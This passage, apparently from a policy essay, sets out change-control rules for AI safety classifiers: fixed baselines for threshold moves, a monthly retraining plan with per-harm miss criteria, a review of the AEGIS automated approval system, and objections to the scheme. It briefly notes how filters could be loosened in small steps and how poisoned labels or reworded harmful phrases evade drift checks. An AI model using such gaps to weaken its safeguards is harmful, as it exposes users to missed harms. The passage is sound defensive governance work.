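Misses rise by 52%, so the request falls well outside the range of 1.96 to 2.06. The 12,000 fewer false alarms don't change that, because the operator judges each criterion separately. They are a reason for the safety owner to approve the request, but the team still has to ask. The fixed baseline also matters, because if the team could measure each move from the previous setting, it could reach 2.3 without anyone's approval in five steps of no more than 10% each.

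The safety owner first needs to know whether the figures are right. In a test set of 1,240 harmful examples, about 103 should score between 2.0 and 2.3. Allowing for chance, the miss rate would rise by between about 6.8 and 9.9 percentage points, which is precise enough for a decision. She would also want the results by language, since the 103 could include most of the harmful examples in a language that has few of them.

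For each extra harmful message that gets through, about 1,440 more harmless ones get through too. Many people would accept that tradeoff for ordinary insults, but few would for requests that could help someone build a weapon. An update affecting those requests would go to the review board anyway.

She should also ask whether the team could get the same benefit another way. The retrained classifier described earlier, with its threshold set at 1.8, also produces 10,700 false alarms a day but lets through only 16 harmful messages. If that version is nearly ready, she could refuse the request, or allow the 2.3 threshold for 30 days and accept about 250 extra misses. The team might not have proposed this alternative, because the two options look the same to it in terms of complaints.

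### A monthly retraining plan

An operator that wants to retrain every month can write a plan with the three parts FDA uses and have it approved once. Suppose the 100 harmful messages a day consist of 80 harassing messages, 18 requests for fraud instructions and 2 requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Because the plan covers weapons requests, the review board has to approve it.

The team's description of modifications covers only new weights in the same architecture, trained on recent messages that staff have labelled under the existing policy. It also specifies how the team will reset the threshold each month, keeping the overall miss rate where it was and taking any improvement as fewer false alarms. New languages, new definitions and a new guarded model are outside the plan.

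The modification protocol covers data, training, tests and release. Its acceptance criteria differ by harm.

| Harm | Messages a day | Reference miss rate | Criterion for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 80 | 17% | Rise of no more than 2 points |
| Fraud instructions | 18 | 12% | Rise of no more than 2 points |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 2 | 5% | No new misses on 300 saved prompts; reference version keeps running |

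For harassment and fraud, the whole confidence interval has to stay within the 2 points when compared with both the latest version and the board-approved reference version. The false-alarm rate must not exceed 2.3%. If the team left the retrained classifier's threshold at 2, its miss rate would rise by about 5 points and it would fail. At a threshold of 1.8, it could pass as long as no single category had become much worse.

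The supply of test examples limits how often the team can release updates. If the two versions disagree on 5% of harmful messages, each test needs about 770 examples. Collecting that many takes ten days for harassment, but 43 days for fraud even if staff find every case. The team would have to reuse some older fraud examples or release only every two months.

Weapons requests are too rare for such a test, and retraining nearly always introduces some new errors. The plan therefore keeps the reference version running alongside the new version for this category and blocks any request that either one flags. A new version can't let through a weapons request that the reference version would have stopped, so the team can release it without asking the safety owner for approval each month. A new version can still lose improvements made since the reference version.

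In the impact assessment, the team works out the worst result the plan permits, and the board accepts that result by signing the plan. If misses for harassment and fraud both rose by the full 2 points, about two more harmful messages a day would get through, or roughly 700 a year.

Suppose that in the fourth month the policy staff decide that advice on reselling tickets with automated software counts as fraud. The old fraud labels no longer apply. Besides retraining on new ones, the team needs separate approval for the change and a new reference miss rate before monthly releases can resume.

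### Turning the rules into automatic decisions

Once an operator has fixed its criteria, software can apply them. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for medical AI. After each retraining, the system gives the new model one of four results: approval, conditional approval (release with closer monitoring), clinical review, or rejection. A separate alarm goes off when the model already in use may be failing.

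The system tests each candidate on a fixed "Golden" set kept out of training. It also checks each incoming batch of data for drift before adding it to the training data. In a trial on predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the system rejected any model with a sensitivity below 65%. It referred a model to clinicians if its sensitivity was below 66%, or more than 1.5 percentage points below the first model's 72.3%. It gave conditional approval when drift was moderate.

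The trial ran for 11 rounds on 4,067 test patients. The first six models passed, and the researchers then built five scenarios to provoke different results. Data from a second hospital led to conditional approval. A model whose sensitivity fell to 70.2% went to clinical review. When corrupted data cut sensitivity to 42.8%, the system rejected the model and raised the alarm. A simpler system with only the 65% floor would have caught only this last failure.

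In the round after the clinical review, the new model's sensitivity was 69.7%, lower than that of the model the system had just referred to clinicians, yet the system approved the new model and raised the alarm about the old one. Afdideh and colleagues present this as a strength, because a threat to the old model makes replacing it more urgent. But they also report that, without the alarm, the same rules would have sent the new model for review. Operators should be wary of approval rules that loosen when conditions get worse. If the old classifier is failing and the new one falls short, people need to choose between them or use a fallback.

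A second trial, on outlining brain tumours in scans, shows how much can depend on the tolerance, which is how far a new model may score below the last approved one. The trial used the Dice score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a model's outline matches an expert's. After approving a model that scored 0.742, the system rejected the next five because each scored lower. With a tolerance of about 0.019, it would have approved the first of the five, which scored 0.723. Because each approval resets the comparison, it would then have approved the other four too. The score would have fallen to 0.698, still above the fixed floor of 0.676, without anyone deciding to accept that decline.

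Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that the provoked results confirm that the software follows its rules, but don't show that it would catch unplanned problems. In a fairer test on real data from two hospitals, the drift check raised no false alarms in 100 batches of each size. It flagged every batch of 500 patients from the other hospital, but only 11% of batches of 200. The thresholds are illustrations, and nobody has used the system in a hospital.

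For safety classifiers, the most serious gap is that the drift check looks only at inputs, so it misses changes in what those inputs mean, as when abusers give a harmless phrase a harmful sense. The system also assumes that labels are correct and has no defence against someone who feeds it misleading training data. The researchers suggest keeping older versions running and watching for sudden disagreement with the new one, but they haven't tested this against attackers.

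Automatic decisions suit routine retraining, where the tests and limits stay the same. Two ideas from AEGIS are worth adopting with any software: a middle result between approval and rejection, and a separate check on the version in service. The separate check is needed because rejecting an update leaves the old classifier running, and that may no longer be safe.

### Objections

Under this scheme, review delays only new architectures, new definitions and the loosening of filters. The team can release a routine retraining as soon as it passes its tests, and an on-call manager can tighten a filter at once. Security staff will object that review slows defence, and the delay could do harm if attackers found a weakness that only a new architecture could fix. The operator would then have to rely on a cruder block, with more false alarms, until the review ended.

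A harder problem is that developers would approve their own plans. Nuclear operators also judge their own changes, but under a licence that the regulator can enforce. Even then, under NEI's guidance, the records that operators must keep and report cover only full evaluations, so a change that was wrongly screened out would never appear in the report. A classifier's operator can avoid this gap by logging every change automatically and giving the outside evaluator the whole log. But an evaluator whom the company pays and can replace is a weaker check than a regulator, and nothing in the scheme makes up for that.

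Severity is also hard to compare across harms. The NRC can express the consequences of many accidents as a radiation dose, but there is no common unit for a racist insult, a stolen pension and a recipe for nerve gas. The scheme avoids some comparisons by setting a separate limit for each harm and not letting a gain in one offset a loss in another. It still requires comparing misses with false alarms. The safety owner makes a value judgement when she decides whether one more harmful message is worth 1,440 fewer interruptions, and the procedure can only record who made that judgement and why.

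Finally, a long list of gates encourages box-ticking. The refinery at Anacortes had the right recommendation on file and didn't carry it out. Adding more forms would make this worse, so the table leaves as much as possible to automatic tests and keeps human approval for decisions that involve judgement. An operator could also watch for long runs of unchanged approvals. If a safety owner has approved 60 requests in a row without changing any, she may have stopped reading them, or the team may be unusually careful. An auditor could find out by slipping in a request with a known flaw.

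### The case for lighter control

A sceptic could argue that most of this is unnecessary. Most safety classifiers deal with spam, insults and other common harms, where one miss does limited damage and an engineer can restore the old version within minutes. Strict approval also held back good updates in Feng and colleagues' simulations. Automatic checks on data files would probably have done more than a committee to prevent the Cloudflare and CrowdStrike failures. The nuclear regulator, which deals with far worse accidents, relaxed its own rule in 1999 and now proposes to relax it again. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that operators could use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal.

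Much of this is right for common harms. An operator of a comment filter could reasonably keep only the log, the automatic tests, a fixed baseline and a tested rollback, and have the safety owner review a sample of changes afterwards. The operator could also widen the range for threshold moves well beyond 10%.

The argument for lighter control is weaker where misses are rare, hidden and serious. Quick rollback helps only if someone notices the problem, and a rise in misses can take weeks to show. The nuclear example also applies only partly, because the NRC relaxed its rule for plants that already had a detailed safety analysis, conservative limits and a regulator able to inspect them. Classifier operators would start with lighter control before they had any of these. For filters against biological weapons, a few days' delay for review would do little harm compared with what an unnoticed loosening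 could do, and even there the scheme lets the operator tighten first and review later.
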